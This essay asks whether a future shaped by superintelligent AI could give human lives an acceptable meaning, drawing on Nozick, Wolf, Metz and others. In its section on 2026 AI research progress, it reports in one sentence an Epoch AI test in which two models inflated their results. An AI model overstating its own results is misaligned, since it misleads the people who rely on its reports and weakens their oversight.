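# Could a future shaped by AI give human lives a meaning that people would accept?

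## What does it mean to ask whether AI could give life meaning?

To ask about the meaning of life is to ask what, if anything, makes human existence matter. One of the oldest answers is that people serve a purpose in some larger plan, most often God's. The American philosopher Robert Nozick and others replied that such a purpose would satisfy people only if it were worthy and drew on what they value most in themselves. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now hope to build machines that outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work. If they succeed, much of what people now do for practical reasons will no longer need doing. The question is whether a world shaped by such machines could still give human lives a meaning, and whether people would accept it.

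Philosophers distinguish meaning in life from the meaning of life. Meaning in life is the significance that an individual person's life can have, to a greater or lesser degree. Albert Einstein's life, for example, seems to have had a lot of it. The meaning of life is the point, if any, of humanity's existence as a whole, such as a purpose for which God created the human race. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, last revised June 2026), a large majority of contemporary analytic philosophers write about the individual and comparatively few about the species. Either kind of meaning could exist without the other, since a person might lead a deeply meaningful life in a species that exists for no purpose, or might play no part in a purpose that humanity does have.

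Meaning in life also differs from happiness. Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give a person whatever pleasant experiences she liked while her body lay idle. A life inside it could be very happy, but very few philosophers consider it meaningful. Meaning differs from moral rightness as well, since a person can add meaning to her life by becoming an excellent dancer, which does not make her more moral. Some philosophers argue that meaning is just a matter of how well off a person objectively is. Against them, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the case of Van Gogh. The reception of his paintings after his death seems to have added meaning to his life, even though he could no longer be well or badly off. So an AI could make everyone comfortable, cheerful and law-abiding without giving anyone's life meaning.

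### What makes a life meaningful

Subjectivists hold that whether a life has meaning depends on what the person living it wants, chooses or cares about. For the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a life is meaningful just to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. Subjectivism was dominant in the middle of the twentieth century. Part of its appeal is that subjectivists can explain why lives have meaning without claiming that anything is valuable independently of human minds. It also fits the common experience of finding meaning in work or company that absorbs us. But it seems to imply that a man has a meaningful life if he devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head and succeeds. Some subjectivists accept this. Others say that only certain attitudes count, such as a considered judgement that one has good reason to value a thing for its own sake.

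Objectivists think that people can care about the wrong things, and that the man with the hairs does. They hold that some activities are worth doing in themselves and merit a person's interest whether or not she takes any. Their usual examples are moral action, enquiry and creative work. A few objectivists go further and say that a person's own attitude is not part of what makes her life meaningful. On this view, a charity worker who relieves a great deal of suffering does not have a less meaningful life because the work bores her. Objectivists still have to explain where this value comes from. They have not agreed on what worthwhile activities have in common, and sceptics such as J. L. Mackie denied that objective values exist.

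The American philosopher Susan Wolf combines the two views. *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf, 2007) argues that meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. Meaning, she writes, "arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Admiring a worthy thing from a distance is not enough; one has to make, protect, promote or honour it. In her examples, a woman who visits her brother in hospital, or stays up all night to sew her daughter's Halloween costume, acts out of love rather than for her own benefit or from duty.

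Wolf tests the idea on Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever. An earlier philosopher, Richard Taylor, had imagined that the gods took pity and put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that made him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thought this made a wretched existence good. Wolf doubts it, because the work is as futile as before. She can picture the contented Sisyphus only as seeing something in the stone that is not there, or as so dulled by the substance that he no longer notices what he is missing. She grants that her view requires some objectivity in judgements of value, so a subjectivist need not accept it. Still, her combination is the most useful of the three positions for thinking about AI, because it separates two things that a powerful machine might supply, the feeling of being engaged and something worth engaging with.

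### Purposes and plans

On some accounts, a life has purpose-based meaning when it serves an end in a larger plan. In the most influential religious version, a person's life matters only to the degree that she helps carry out God's plan for the universe. But a person can be related to an end in quite different ways.

A conscript ordered to guard a bridge has an assigned purpose, one that somebody else has set for him. Wolf mentions conscripted soldiers among the people who may know that their work is valuable and still reasonably feel that their lives lack meaning. If the conscript comes to believe in defending the town and would stay at the bridge without orders, he has adopted the purpose as his own, though it is still assigned. People also adopt purposes that nobody assigned, such as learning the cello. Such a purpose may well give meaning to a life, but this is purpose-based meaning in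 the strict sense only if the playing serves some larger plan, which it seldom does.

A person can also contribute to a good that nobody planned. In another of Wolf's variations, Sisyphus's stone happens to scare away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community and spread disease. He does not know this and would not care if he did. Wolf sees no reason to call his life more meaningful for this, though an objectivist who looks only at results could disagree. On her view, the same labour would be much more meaningful if he learned of the people and came to care about them, even though nobody had planned the benefit.

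### The future in question

The question assumes a favourable future in which someone safely builds a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. It also assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning that its aims fit the aims or interests of the people it serves, and that everyone shares in the wealth it creates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from much the same assumptions in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He describes the outcome as a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical end, and adds that human nature itself would become fully malleable.

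Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, describes its distinction between "shallow redundancy", the loss of jobs to machines, and "deep redundancy", which extends to almost everything a person might do, including self-improvement. A retired person today still has to exercise to be fit and study to speak Italian. In Bostrom's world, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept and an AI could edit the language into her brain, so she could still exercise and study but would no longer need to.

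None of this is a prediction that things will go well. In his November 2026 commentary *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no plan likely to produce a good outcome if someone built superintelligence in 2027. The favourable case is still worth studying because, if people could not find meaning in it, safety and plenty would not be enough, and it would be better to know this beforehand.

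When Bostrom's book came out, Hammerton expected many readers to find its question a low priority. The question looks less remote after 2026, when AI systems took over a growing part of AI research. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. These figures are OpenAI's own, and the company cautioned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks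 researchers choose to delegate.

An outside test produced more modest results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published on 9 October by the research group Epoch AI, described a test in which two leading models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that neither had seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gains, and both models inflated their results. Owen and Bye concluded that AI remained far from automating AI research, although progress had been exceptionally fast.

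Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ widely. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this estimate in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that the new evidence concerns the automation of AI research and does not show that success there would carry over to every other field. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does far worse on messy real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. There is also no agreed threshold for calling a system superintelligent, as NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* noted, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means. The philosophical question does not depend on which forecast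 is right, but it is more urgent if superintelligence is near.

### Where the meaning might come from

One of three ways such a future might supply meaning is that humanity might find its point in having created AI. This is mainly a proposal about the meaning of life, since the species would get the credit. It is less clear what would follow for a bus driver who had no hand in the work. It is also unclear whether creating AI would count as a purpose or as a good that people contributed to without anyone planning it. Even the human share in the work is changing. Infobae reported that researchers on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, credited people with every central idea; for its successor in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

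An AI might also give people purposes. It could enlist them in its own aims, a role roughly like God's in the religious account. Or, if it didn't need their help, it could devise challenges for their benefit. Bostrom calls this "artificial purpose", meaning a goal or need that someone creates to give people something to strive for.

The remaining possibility is that a superintelligence could provide health, time, education and peace, and leave people to find their own meaning in friendship, understanding, art or caring for one another. This proposal requires the least of the AI, but it assumes that people would still find meaning in these things when the AI could do so much of the caring and discovering better than they could.

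### Two senses of "accept"

The claim that people would accept one of these proposals may be psychological, meaning that people offered such a role or life would embrace it and feel that it had meaning. Surveys and experiments can provide evidence about that. The claim may instead be that people would be right to embrace it. Warranted acceptance means accepting something as meaningful for good reasons, rather than merely coming to feel that it is.

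People can accept a meaning without having good reason to, or have good reason to accept one and fail to. Taylor's drugged Sisyphus embraces his stone wholeheartedly, though if Wolf is right he has no good reason to. The bored charity worker has every reason to embrace her work but cannot. How much the two senses of acceptance differ depends partly on one's theory of meaning. For a simple subjectivist, meaning depends only on what a person cares about, so the two senses nearly coincide. An objectivist must allow that a whole population could be content with something worthless. The difference would matter more than usual in Bostrom's future, where human nature is malleable. An AI could produce the feeling of acceptance directly, so the feeling would be weak evidence that people had reason to accept their lives as meaningful.

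Nozick's reply to the old answer, that not just any purpose would satisfy people, can also be taken in either sense. It may be a prediction about how people would react, which experience could refute, or a judgement about what deserves their satisfaction, which experience could not refute.

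## Why might being given a purpose fail to make a life meaningful?

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a purpose assigned by God could make a life meaningful, and several of their objections would apply to a purpose from any source.

### The purpose theory

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, calls the religious account "purpose theory". In its strict form, this is the view that a person's life has meaning exactly to the extent that she fulfils a purpose God has assigned to her. On this view, someone who rejects that purpose has a meaningless life, and if God does not exist, everyone does.

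Metz thinks that critics have often misread the theory. It does not claim that God exists, so neither atheism nor the existence of evil refutes it. An atheist can accept it and conclude that nobody's life has meaning. The theory also does not guarantee everyone a meaningful life, because a person has to fulfil the purpose, not just have one. Most defenders add that she must do so freely. The theory could be true even if nobody knew what God's purpose was. Metz points out that philosophers still take utilitarianism seriously, even though utilitarians have great trouble knowing which action will produce the best results.

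With these misreadings corrected, the theory has several strengths. It makes clear what it means to exist for a reason. It makes meaning more than satisfying whatever desires a person happens to have. It also allows that some people fail to live meaningfully, while keeping a meaningful life within reach of almost everybody, since a hospital porter could presumably fulfil God's purpose as completely as a great scientist.

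According to the main argument that only God's purpose can give a life meaning, a meaningful life has to consist of things that are really worth doing, above all living up to moral rules that bind everyone. Defenders say that only God's purpose could make anything worth doing in that sense. They grant that animal pleasures and satisfied desires could exist in a godless universe, but not the higher goods. Critics point to sources of meaning outside morality, such as art. Defenders answer that these also presuppose objective value, so the dispute is about where objective value comes from, if there is any.

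Some atheists accept that objective value depends on God. In *Existentialism is a Humanism*, the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) mocked the professors who, around 1880, had hoped to drop God and keep honesty, progress and humanity unchanged. He thought that without God, nothing is good independently of human choice. But secular philosophers have several rival accounts of objective value, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from clear that such value could come only from God's will.

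Even if the argument succeeds for God, it doesn't show that a purpose given by anything else would make a life meaningful. God's purpose is supposed to confer meaning because God is the source of value itself. A superintelligence would come into existence in a universe where things already mattered or did not, so there would have to be some other reason to think its purposes could make a life meaningful.

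### The paper-knife and the footman

An artisan who makes a paper-knife knows beforehand what it is for. Sartre thought believers picture God as such an artisan, who makes each person according to a conception already in his mind. Since Sartre denied that God exists, he denied that there was any such conception. He held that people exist first and then make themselves what they are by what they choose and do, and that this gives them a greater dignity than a stone or a table.

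Philosophers often credit Sartre with the objection that a divine purpose would degrade us, but his lecture "Existentialism Is a Humanism" is mainly about what follows if there is no God. Metz quotes his remark that only existentialism is compatible with human dignity, which Sartre directs at materialists because he thinks they reduce a person to a set of predetermined reactions.

Kurt Baier argued in a 1957 lecture that assigning a person a purpose is insulting. He said a dog is none the worse for having no purpose, but a person is demeaned by being given one. If a guest at a garden party asks a man in livery "What are you for?", she insults him by treating him like a gadget, a domestic animal or a slave, as if his own aims counted for little or nothing. Baier thought that the view that life gets its meaning from an assigned purpose demeans all of humanity in the same way.

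Metz formulates an argument that nobody's life could get its meaning from a purpose assigned by God. Assigning a rational being an end treats her capacity for choice as a mere tool, which is wrong. God is morally perfect and does no wrong, so God could not assign anyone a purpose. One could also draw the simpler conclusion that fulfilling a degrading purpose adds no meaning to a life.

Baier's objection holds even if God's purpose would be good for us, because he objects to degradation rather than harm, and a tool that benefits from its use is still a tool. It also holds even though people regard one another as useful all the time, because asking a stranger what she does for a living does not imply that she exists only to do it.

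The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists John Cottingham and Kirk Lougheed among the philosophers who have replied to such concerns. Metz replies by asking what exactly would make God's treatment of people disrespectful. One possibility is the threat of hell. A just state can threaten lawbreakers with punishment without disrespecting them, as long as the punishment is deserved. But no finite wrong could deserve infinite punishment, so Metz advises defenders of the theory to give up eternal damnation. Another possibility is the offer of heaven, which people are hardly in a position to refuse. Offering a starving woman food in exchange for a kidney is exploitation. Metz doubts that offering her food for part-time work in a soup kitchen would be, and he thinks offering heaven in return for a moral life is more like the second offer.

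Metz suggests that God could avoid insulting people by asking them to fulfil a purpose rather than commanding them, much as a father might tell his adult daughter that he raised her in the hope that there would be one more good person in the world. Baier might still object to creating someone for an end at all. Metz concedes that a couple who have a child mainly because they would like a musician in the family may wrong her, even if they never push her towards an instrument. But he denies that every such end is objectionable. In his view, a creator who hopes that a person will be good, and who relies only on reasons and requests, uses her as a means but not *merely* as a means.

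Metz's reply is convincing for the purpose he chooses, which is being good. A person can be good whether she is a musician, a farmer or a nurse, and she has to work out for herself what goodness requires. Baier's complaint becomes more convincing as a purpose comes closer to a job description.

Free moral choice also helps explain why an all-powerful God would want anything from people. Some critics argue that a God who needed help would not be omnipotent. Metz answers that even an omnipotent being cannot do what is logically impossible, which, on a common view of free will, includes making someone else choose freely. People could therefore contribute something God could not supply alone.

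Other defences are weaker. Metz (2002), in *Recent Work on the Meaning of Life*, reports the suggestion that God's purpose might be for us to pursue our own purposes. This protects our autonomy but gives the assigned purpose very little content. He also reports the reply that even a manipulative God would not be disrespectful, because God is a higher being than we are. But if higher rank were enough to excuse manipulation, any being far enough above us could use us as it liked.

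### Bred for food

In "The Absurd" (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines us discovering that other creatures bred the human race for its meat. We would then have a purpose, and most of us would presumably fulfil it. Nagel argues that this would not give our lives meaning. We would not know what significance the breeders' own lives had, and although our role would matter to them, it is not clear how it would matter to us. If he is right, a person can fulfil an assigned purpose in a larger plan without her life gaining any meaning from it.

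Believers will object that God does not treat people as a farmer treats cattle. Nagel acknowledged that people who serve God hope to share in his glory, whereas a chicken gets no share in the glory of a good stew. But he thought that sharing in a larger purpose would not end doubt, since anyone who can step back from her own life and ask what the point of it is can ask the same about God's plan. This argument does less damage to purpose theory than the farming example, because if it works, it works equally well against learning the cello or raising a family. It gives no special reason to distrust purposes that come from someone else.

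The example is hard to dismiss, and similar cases are common in the literature, including one of Nozick's. A defender could insist that being food would make our lives meaningful if God wished it, but Metz remarks that those who say so do it "at the risk of cracked teeth". Most defenders instead add the condition that the purpose must be noble or exalting.

A noble purpose solves only part of the problem. Nagel's second reason was that the role would not matter to the people who filled it, and that can be true of a noble purpose too. Wolf's conscripts and her Sisyphus, who scares away vultures, both do some good that may mean nothing to them. A purpose can matter to the person who serves it only if she knows what it is and cares about it.

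The philosopher Tim Mulgan, in *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, describes nearly the reverse of Nagel's case. He supposes that the universe has a purpose but that human beings are irrelevant to it and have no assigned role. We could still study the purpose, admire the God behind it, and give more weight to activities that reflect it. If God made the universe for the sake of complex phenomena that follow simple laws, for example, people would have a new reason to rank ordered, imaginative work above frivolous pleasures. Mulgan admits that he has yet to convert anyone to this view, and had to invent the believers who explain in his book how it affects their lives. But the possibility is enough to show that we could find something to care about in a plan that has no place for us, just as we could have a place in the breeders' plan without caring about it, although purpose theorists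 tend to link the two.

### Is the purpose good because God chose it?

If the purpose has to be noble, we can ask what makes it noble. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The purpose theorist faces the same choice. If God assigns a purpose because it is worth pursuing, then it was worth pursuing before he assigned it, and its own worth, rather than the assignment, seems to explain why pursuing it gives a life meaning. If it is worth pursuing only because God assigns it, then God had no reason to prefer it to any other purpose. His choice was arbitrary, and being food would have given a life meaning just as well.

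A traditional reply to the charge that God's purposes are arbitrary is that goodness lies in his nature. A loving God could not have chosen cruelty, even though he does not consult any standard outside himself. This may answer the charge, but it moves the source of value from what God wants to what God is, and a person might relate to what God is through worship, for example, rather than by carrying out a task.

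Purpose theorists can also accept that the worth of a purpose doesn't depend on God's will. Metz points out that they need not think God's will creates morality. They could hold that a life gains meaning when a person meets independent moral standards because God has asked her to. They would then have to explain why God's request is necessary for the meaning.

Metz is not convinced by the usual explanations of why fulfilling God's purpose would make a life meaningful. Some believers say that God rewards those who fulfil it, but then the meaning seems to lie in the reward or its justice, and an impersonal force such as karma could provide both. Others say that without God our existence would be an accident, but if God was free not to create us, our existence still depends on a choice that could have gone the other way. A third explanation is that God gives us a part in a plan on the scale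 of the universe. Metz replies that people who could travel at close to the speed of light, as in *Star Trek*, could carry out enormous plans of their own.

Metz argues that explaining why God alone could give life meaning requires appealing to features that no other being could have. He suggests being outside time, unchanging, without parts and without limits. Such a being might well be worth orienting a life towards, but it is hard to see how it could have a purpose for anyone, because adopting an end, telling people about it and responding to what they do all seem to take time and involve change. So the features that would make God the only source of meaning appear to rule out his assigning purposes. Metz put this argument forward tentatively, and Poettcker disputes it in *Defending the Purpose Theory of Meaning in Life*. Even if Metz is right, the argument affects only those who think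 that there could be no meaning at all without God.

### Lives without a plan

Many philosophers reject strict purpose theory because of particular lives. Albert Einstein, Nelson Mandela and Pablo Picasso seem to have led notably meaningful lives, even if God does not exist. Strict purpose theory implies that their lives would have been meaningless without God.

A believer may reply that Einstein was serving God's plan without knowing it. Perhaps he was, but the objection concerns what his life would have meant if there were no plan. A consistent defender has to say that his physics and Mandela's struggle against apartheid would then have been worth nothing. Anyone convinced that all value depends on God can accept this without contradiction, so the examples cannot refute the theory on their own, but they show how much a person has to give up to keep it. Most people are surer that some lives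 are meaningful than they are of any theory about the origin of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even religiously inclined philosophers have lately found it hard to deny that lives like these could be meaningful without God.

Largely for this reason, most contemporary philosophers who connect meaning with God or a soul hold the moderate view that a life could have some meaning without God, but God's plan would add much more. Richard Swinburne thinks that having a part in the plan would give a life "a cosmic significance" rather than one limited to a small region of space and time. Cottingham adds that a person who fulfilled God's purpose would please a perfect being, who would remember her forever.

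In his later work, Metz questions whether people in general would have more meaningful lives if God existed. If pleasing God would add greatly to the meaning of a life, displeasing him should take away about as much. That is a fair point, but it does not show that those who fulfilled God's purpose would gain nothing. In 2000, Metz thought that almost no secular philosopher would dispute the moderate claim. Some now do, because they think God's presence would also prevent other kinds of meaning.

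The moderate view fits what often happens between people. Suppose a man plants trees on a bare hillside because his dying mother asked him to. The trees would be worth planting anyway, but her request makes the work part of his relationship with her, so it may well mean more to him. Her request would not have added meaning if the task had been to count blades of grass, or if she had tricked him into it.

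The objections therefore show that being assigned a purpose is not enough to make a life meaningful. They do not show that a good purpose loses its value when it comes from someone else, provided that the person can see why it is good and is free to refuse it. A conscript who has adopted the defence of the town as his own purpose has no reason to value it less because an officer sent him to the bridge.

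## What did Nozick require of a purpose?

Nozick devoted most of the last chapter of *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) to the meaning of life. *Buscando conexões* (Moncavo, 2023) traces Nozick's argument from two common beliefs, that death threatens to make life meaningless and that a role in God's plan could give it meaning. Nozick rejects both beliefs as they stand but thinks each is partly right. His conditions on a purpose come from his discussion of God's plan.

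### A role in God's plan

Nozick asks whether people would be content with any role at all, as long as God assigned it. In one example, quoted in Lacey's *Robert Nozick* (2001), the role is as trivial as "fixing a mildly annoying leaky faucet". Few people would be satisfied to learn that humanity exists for something so minor. We would want the role to be important, ideally as important as possible.

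In the second example, human beings provide "needed food for passing intergalactic travellers who were important". This resembles Nagel's story of people bred for meat, but Nozick stipulates that the travellers matter and need the food, so the role is not trivial. It is still unwelcome, because people contribute to the good result only by being used up. Serving as a warning to others would be unwelcome too, even if they learned a great deal from our mistakes. Nozick wants the role to be positive, which fits his suggestion earlier in the chapter that a meaningful life is one whose pattern offers other people a positive lesson.

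The role must also draw on qualities that we prize or are proud of. Moncavo's example of a role that doesn't is supplying carbon dioxide to plants. That might be important to the plants, and it does us no harm, but we would do it just as well if we had never had a thought or loved anyone. Finally, the role must use the qualities we prize in a way connected with our reasons for prizing them.

Nozick does not claim that a role meeting these conditions would make life meaningful. We could still ask why playing it should give our lives meaning, so the conditions are at most necessary.

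### One example, four conditions

The last condition is the hardest to picture, and an example helps separate it from the others. Suppose that people's brains give off a faint electrical field when they think hard. A distant and admirable civilisation needs this field to run its hospitals, and created humans to produce it.

This role is important, since many lives depend on it. It is positive, because the field heals the sick and people lose nothing by producing it. It also draws on intelligence, which most people prize. But we prize intelligence because it lets us find out what is true, solve problems and make things, and the civilisation has no interest in any of that. A bungled proof gives off the same field as a sound one if it takes as much effort. If a heated wire gave off the same field, the civilisation could use wires instead. The role therefore meets the first three conditions but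 fails the fourth.

Small changes to the story would make it fail the other conditions instead. If the field only stopped a tap from dripping, the role would be trivial. If the civilisation showed us to its children as an example of wasted effort, the role would not be positive. If our digestion produced the field, the role would not draw on anything we prize.

The role would meet all four conditions if the civilisation needed our help with a medical problem that only careful thought could solve. The planners would then care whether we got the answer right, as we do.

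### What is the planner's purpose worth?

A role can be important to a plan that is itself pointless. Nozick illustrates this with a fable, retold by Moncavo, in which God worries that his own existence has no meaning. He creates a world, and the task absorbs all his powers, but the finished world looks to him like a mere object, full of creatures as purposeless as he is. He then decides to devise a grand plan that gives the creatures a purpose, and giving them one will be his own purpose.

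Nozick asks why two people could not give meaning to each other's existence without God, if God and human beings can do so in this way. He also argues that a plan made only to give somebody a purpose is arbitrary, because any other plan would have served equally well. To succeed, the plan must have some point apart from the meaning it is supposed to provide.

The planner's power doesn't supply that point. Our universe might be a toy that a child in some vast civilisation put together. The child would have made everything we see, but that wouldn't make the child's purposes meaningful. Or scientists might create short-lived animals and keep them in a laboratory. The scientists would be like gods to the animals. Nozick thinks it would be "unbearably poignant" if the cleverest animal began to do something like worshipping the absent scientist.

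Moncavo adds an example in which humans are the creators. If people built highly intelligent robots in their own image to make human life more pleasant, the robots' purpose might matter to people. But that purpose would not necessarily give the robots' existence meaning or oblige them to be loyal to the design. The same reasoning applies if a machine has the plan and people have a role in it.

A believer can reply that God is nothing like a child with a toy, and Nozick could agree. His examples are meant to show that creating us and being much more powerful than us are not enough to make a being's purposes meaningful, so a believer has to say what else about God would make them so. The most promising answer Nozick finds is that God is unlimited, which is a fact about God's nature rather than his plans.

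### Reaching beyond oneself

Nozick reaches the same idea by considering people's fear of death. Those who don't expect an afterlife often hope to leave traces, through children, a great work or a discovery. As with a role in God's plan, not just any trace will do, since it has to show that the person's life was significant. Some people even worry about thermodynamics, because the universe may eventually run down and erase every trace of us.

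Nozick concludes that people who look for meaning want to get beyond the limits of their own lives. He holds that the narrower a life's limits, the less meaning it has. In the narrowest life, one moment has nothing to do with the next. A life organised around plans for one's own comfort is less narrow, but it still concerns only oneself. Someone who raises children, keeps up a tradition, or works for justice or truth connects her life with something outside it.

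Suppose a woman's life has meaning because of what she does for her village. We can ask what the meaning of the village is. If the answer is its place in a nation's history, we can ask the same about the nation, and then about humanity. However wide the context, we can imagine standing outside it and seeing it as one limited thing among others. Nozick thinks we could do this even with the life of a messiah, and ask how important it is to bring salvation to "the third planet of a minor off-center star". If each thing gets its meaning only from something further that has meaning, the questions never end and it is unclear where any meaning comes from.

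Moncavo suggests that Paul Edwards would call judging a life's meaning from the point of view of the universe an unjustifiably high standard, since other points of view are also valid. Nozick replies that meaning consists in a connection with a wider context, so the widest context is the right one to judge it by. That doesn't seem to follow. A remark gets much of its meaning from the conversation around it, but people can understand it without surveying every conversation ever held.

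Schmidtz (2001), in *The Meanings of Life*, makes a similar complaint about pessimists in general. They look for somewhere a life makes no difference, such as the cosmos, and conclude that it makes no difference anywhere. He advises people to look instead where their lives do make a difference, for example to their families. He also asks why traces should have to be permanent. Getting the highest mark in a school calculus class can truly mean a lot at the time, even if it means nothing thirty years later.

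### The unlimited

Nozick thinks that one way to end the questions would be to find something with no limits, since nobody could stand outside it and ask about its place in something larger. Being infinite is not enough. The numbers go on for ever, but they leave out trees and philosophy books. Time may be endless in both directions, but it also leaves out other things. Nozick considers thought too, because we can think about anything, but thinking about a thing is only one way of being connected with it.

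Something unlimited would have to include everything, even every possibility. Nozick sees that if nothing lies outside the unlimited, it may make no sense to ask about its meaning, and then it is hard to see how it could give our lives meaning. He suggests that the unlimited might be its own meaning, which is impossible for anything limited. People could share in that meaning by being connected with the unlimited, as in Western religions, or by being unlimited in their own deepest nature, as in some Indian philosophy. According to the essay *Transcending Limits*, he also considers the theory that being unlimited is itself a limit, which the unlimited overcomes by turning all or part of itself into finite beings like us.

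Nozick writes, "To be one way and not another is to have limits", so no human description could truly apply to something unlimited. Having a purpose would be one such description. This is partly why Metz doubts that a God who was the only source of meaning could assign purposes. Metz adds that Nozick overlooks this difficulty at one point in the chapter but notices it at another.

There is also no assurance that anything unlimited exists. Its existence would give life meaning, but that is no reason to believe in it.

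### Stopping at value

Later in the chapter, Nozick proposes another way to stop the regress. A meaningful life has to be connected with something that is not trivial, but that thing need not have a meaning of its own if it is valuable in itself. A person who treats someone else ethically, for example, responds to that person's value and so connects with a value outside her own life. Nozick sums up the meaning of a life as "its place in a wider context of value". How much meaning a life has depends on the range of values it is connected with and on how strong and close the connections are.

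The value does not have to be infinite. A person can get beyond her own limits by connecting with something that also has limits, which Nozick calls limited transcendence. This gives her life limited meaning rather than none, since, as he remarks, "there are many numbers between zero and infinity".

Nozick had already taken the main step in 1981, but he stated the point more directly in *The Examined Life* (1989). Chang and Pitassi (2020), in *The Relational Account of Meaning in Life*, explain that he now treated meaning and value as two kinds of worth. We find a thing's meaning by looking at what it is connected with, and its intrinsic value by looking only at the thing itself. A chain of meanings can therefore end in something valuable without raising the same question again.

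In *The Examined Life*, Nozick also separated value from importance. He thought chess had value, and some meaning because it connects to larger themes of combat, but no importance, because it has no impact beyond itself. So although he wanted a role in God's plan to be important, he did not think everything meaningful had to be.

Moncavo doubts that value can stop the questions. She argues that we can step back from a valuable activity and ask why it should matter on a tiny planet circling a small star. When Nozick discussed God's plan, he considered the reply that fulfilling it would be good, and objected that doing something good need not give life meaning. Moncavo thinks he therefore has no right to rely on goodness later. In her view, he should have kept to the conclusion that only the unlimited would do, however unwelcome it was.

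Her first objection is weaker than her second. A nurse who relieves a child's pain has done something good, and it would be no less good if there were a billion more galaxies. Asking about the wider context may show that the act has little influence, but not that it has no value. Nozick can reply to the second objection that a life gets its meaning from being connected with value outside itself, and not simply from being good. But he would then be telling us what he takes meaning to be, with little further argument for why such a connection should amount to meaning.

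### Must the value lie outside oneself?

Philosophers call Nozick's view relational because it holds that a life gets its meaning from its relation to something outside it. Metz has argued that people can also gain meaning within themselves. Chang and Pitassi quote his examples, which include standing by one's convictions, being true to oneself, overcoming an addiction, refusing to be bossed around and discovering new particles. The integrity, self-respect and knowledge in these examples all seem to lie within the person.

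Chang and Pitassi think that Nozick could answer many of these cases. A physicist who discovers a particle is connected with a fact about the world. A courageous person may be connected with an objective moral order, if there is one. They offer a similar answer to Metz's harder example of someone who finds meaning by realising that she is a spiritual being. She comes to know a true proposition, which is not part of her soul.

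That last answer makes the relational view harder to refute but less informative. If learning a truth about oneself counts as reaching beyond oneself, it is hard to think of a conscious activity that doesn't. Chang and Pitassi offer this answer only as a possible defence. It also doesn't seem to describe what matters to a recovering addict, who may be glad above all to have regained control of her own life.

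They find Metz's complaint more persuasive, that the view does not identify anything specific to meaning. Stephen Darwall has argued that a person's life goes well for her when she actively engages with things of worth, such as music or parenthood. This is almost the same as Nozick's account of meaning. If both are right, it is unclear what "meaning" adds to talk of living well.

Chang and Pitassi also propose their own counterexamples. In one, the gods give Sisyphus a deep desire to do nothing, and he lies on the mountain in bliss. In another, he gets the same bliss by plugging into Nozick's experience machine. They argue that the two lives seem about equally meaningful, but the relational view implies that only the second Sisyphus gains any meaning, because only he is connected with something outside himself. But Nozick required a connection with external value, not just with an external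 object. The machine causes the pleasure, but in both stories whatever value the pleasure has lies in Sisyphus's own experience, so a defender of Nozick could say that neither Sisyphus gains meaning.

Their other two cases concern God. Christians traditionally believe that one God exists as three persons, and if these persons have always loved one another, God could have had a meaningful life before anything else existed. Aristotle's God does nothing but contemplate himself, which might be meaningful too. Chang and Pitassi acknowledge the objection that, in the first case, each person of the Trinity loves someone other than himself. The second case avoids that objection, but few people have firm views about whether such a being's life would have meaning.

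The example of the recovering addict gives a better reason to doubt that all meaning comes from outside. Chang and Pitassi allow, as Metz suggests, that meaning could require relations to things beyond oneself without consisting only of them. They note that most standard examples of meaningful activity, such as family life or helping the poor, involve such relations.

### Meaning or pride?

One might suspect that Nozick's conditions have more to do with vanity than with meaning, because he asks which roles would satisfy us and mentions qualities we are proud of. We would be humiliated to learn that humanity exists to fix a tap, but our humiliation would not prove that we exist for something grander.

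Meaning and esteem are more closely connected than this objection allows. Metz takes the question of life's meaning to be what about our lives, apart from bare survival, could be worthy of great esteem, though he admits that this is somewhat controversial. But being worthy of esteem is different from receiving it. An aristocratic family may be proud of its pure blood, and a plan that used that blood would flatter the family without giving anyone's life meaning. A nurse may not value her own patience, though it deserves admiration. Nozick's conditions are more convincing if "qualities we prize" means qualities we have good reason to prize.

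A subjectivist may say there is no such further standard. Pomona College's *Octave's Second Presentation* (2017), a set of philosophy seminar notes, argues that things can be meaningful only to someone with a point of view, which the universe does not have. If so, our own esteem decides the matter because nothing else could. We also wouldn't need to transcend our limits, since we could give meaning to our small lives directly. But this view has the usual problem with subjectivism, which is that a person could make any role meaningful by prizing whatever the role happened to use.

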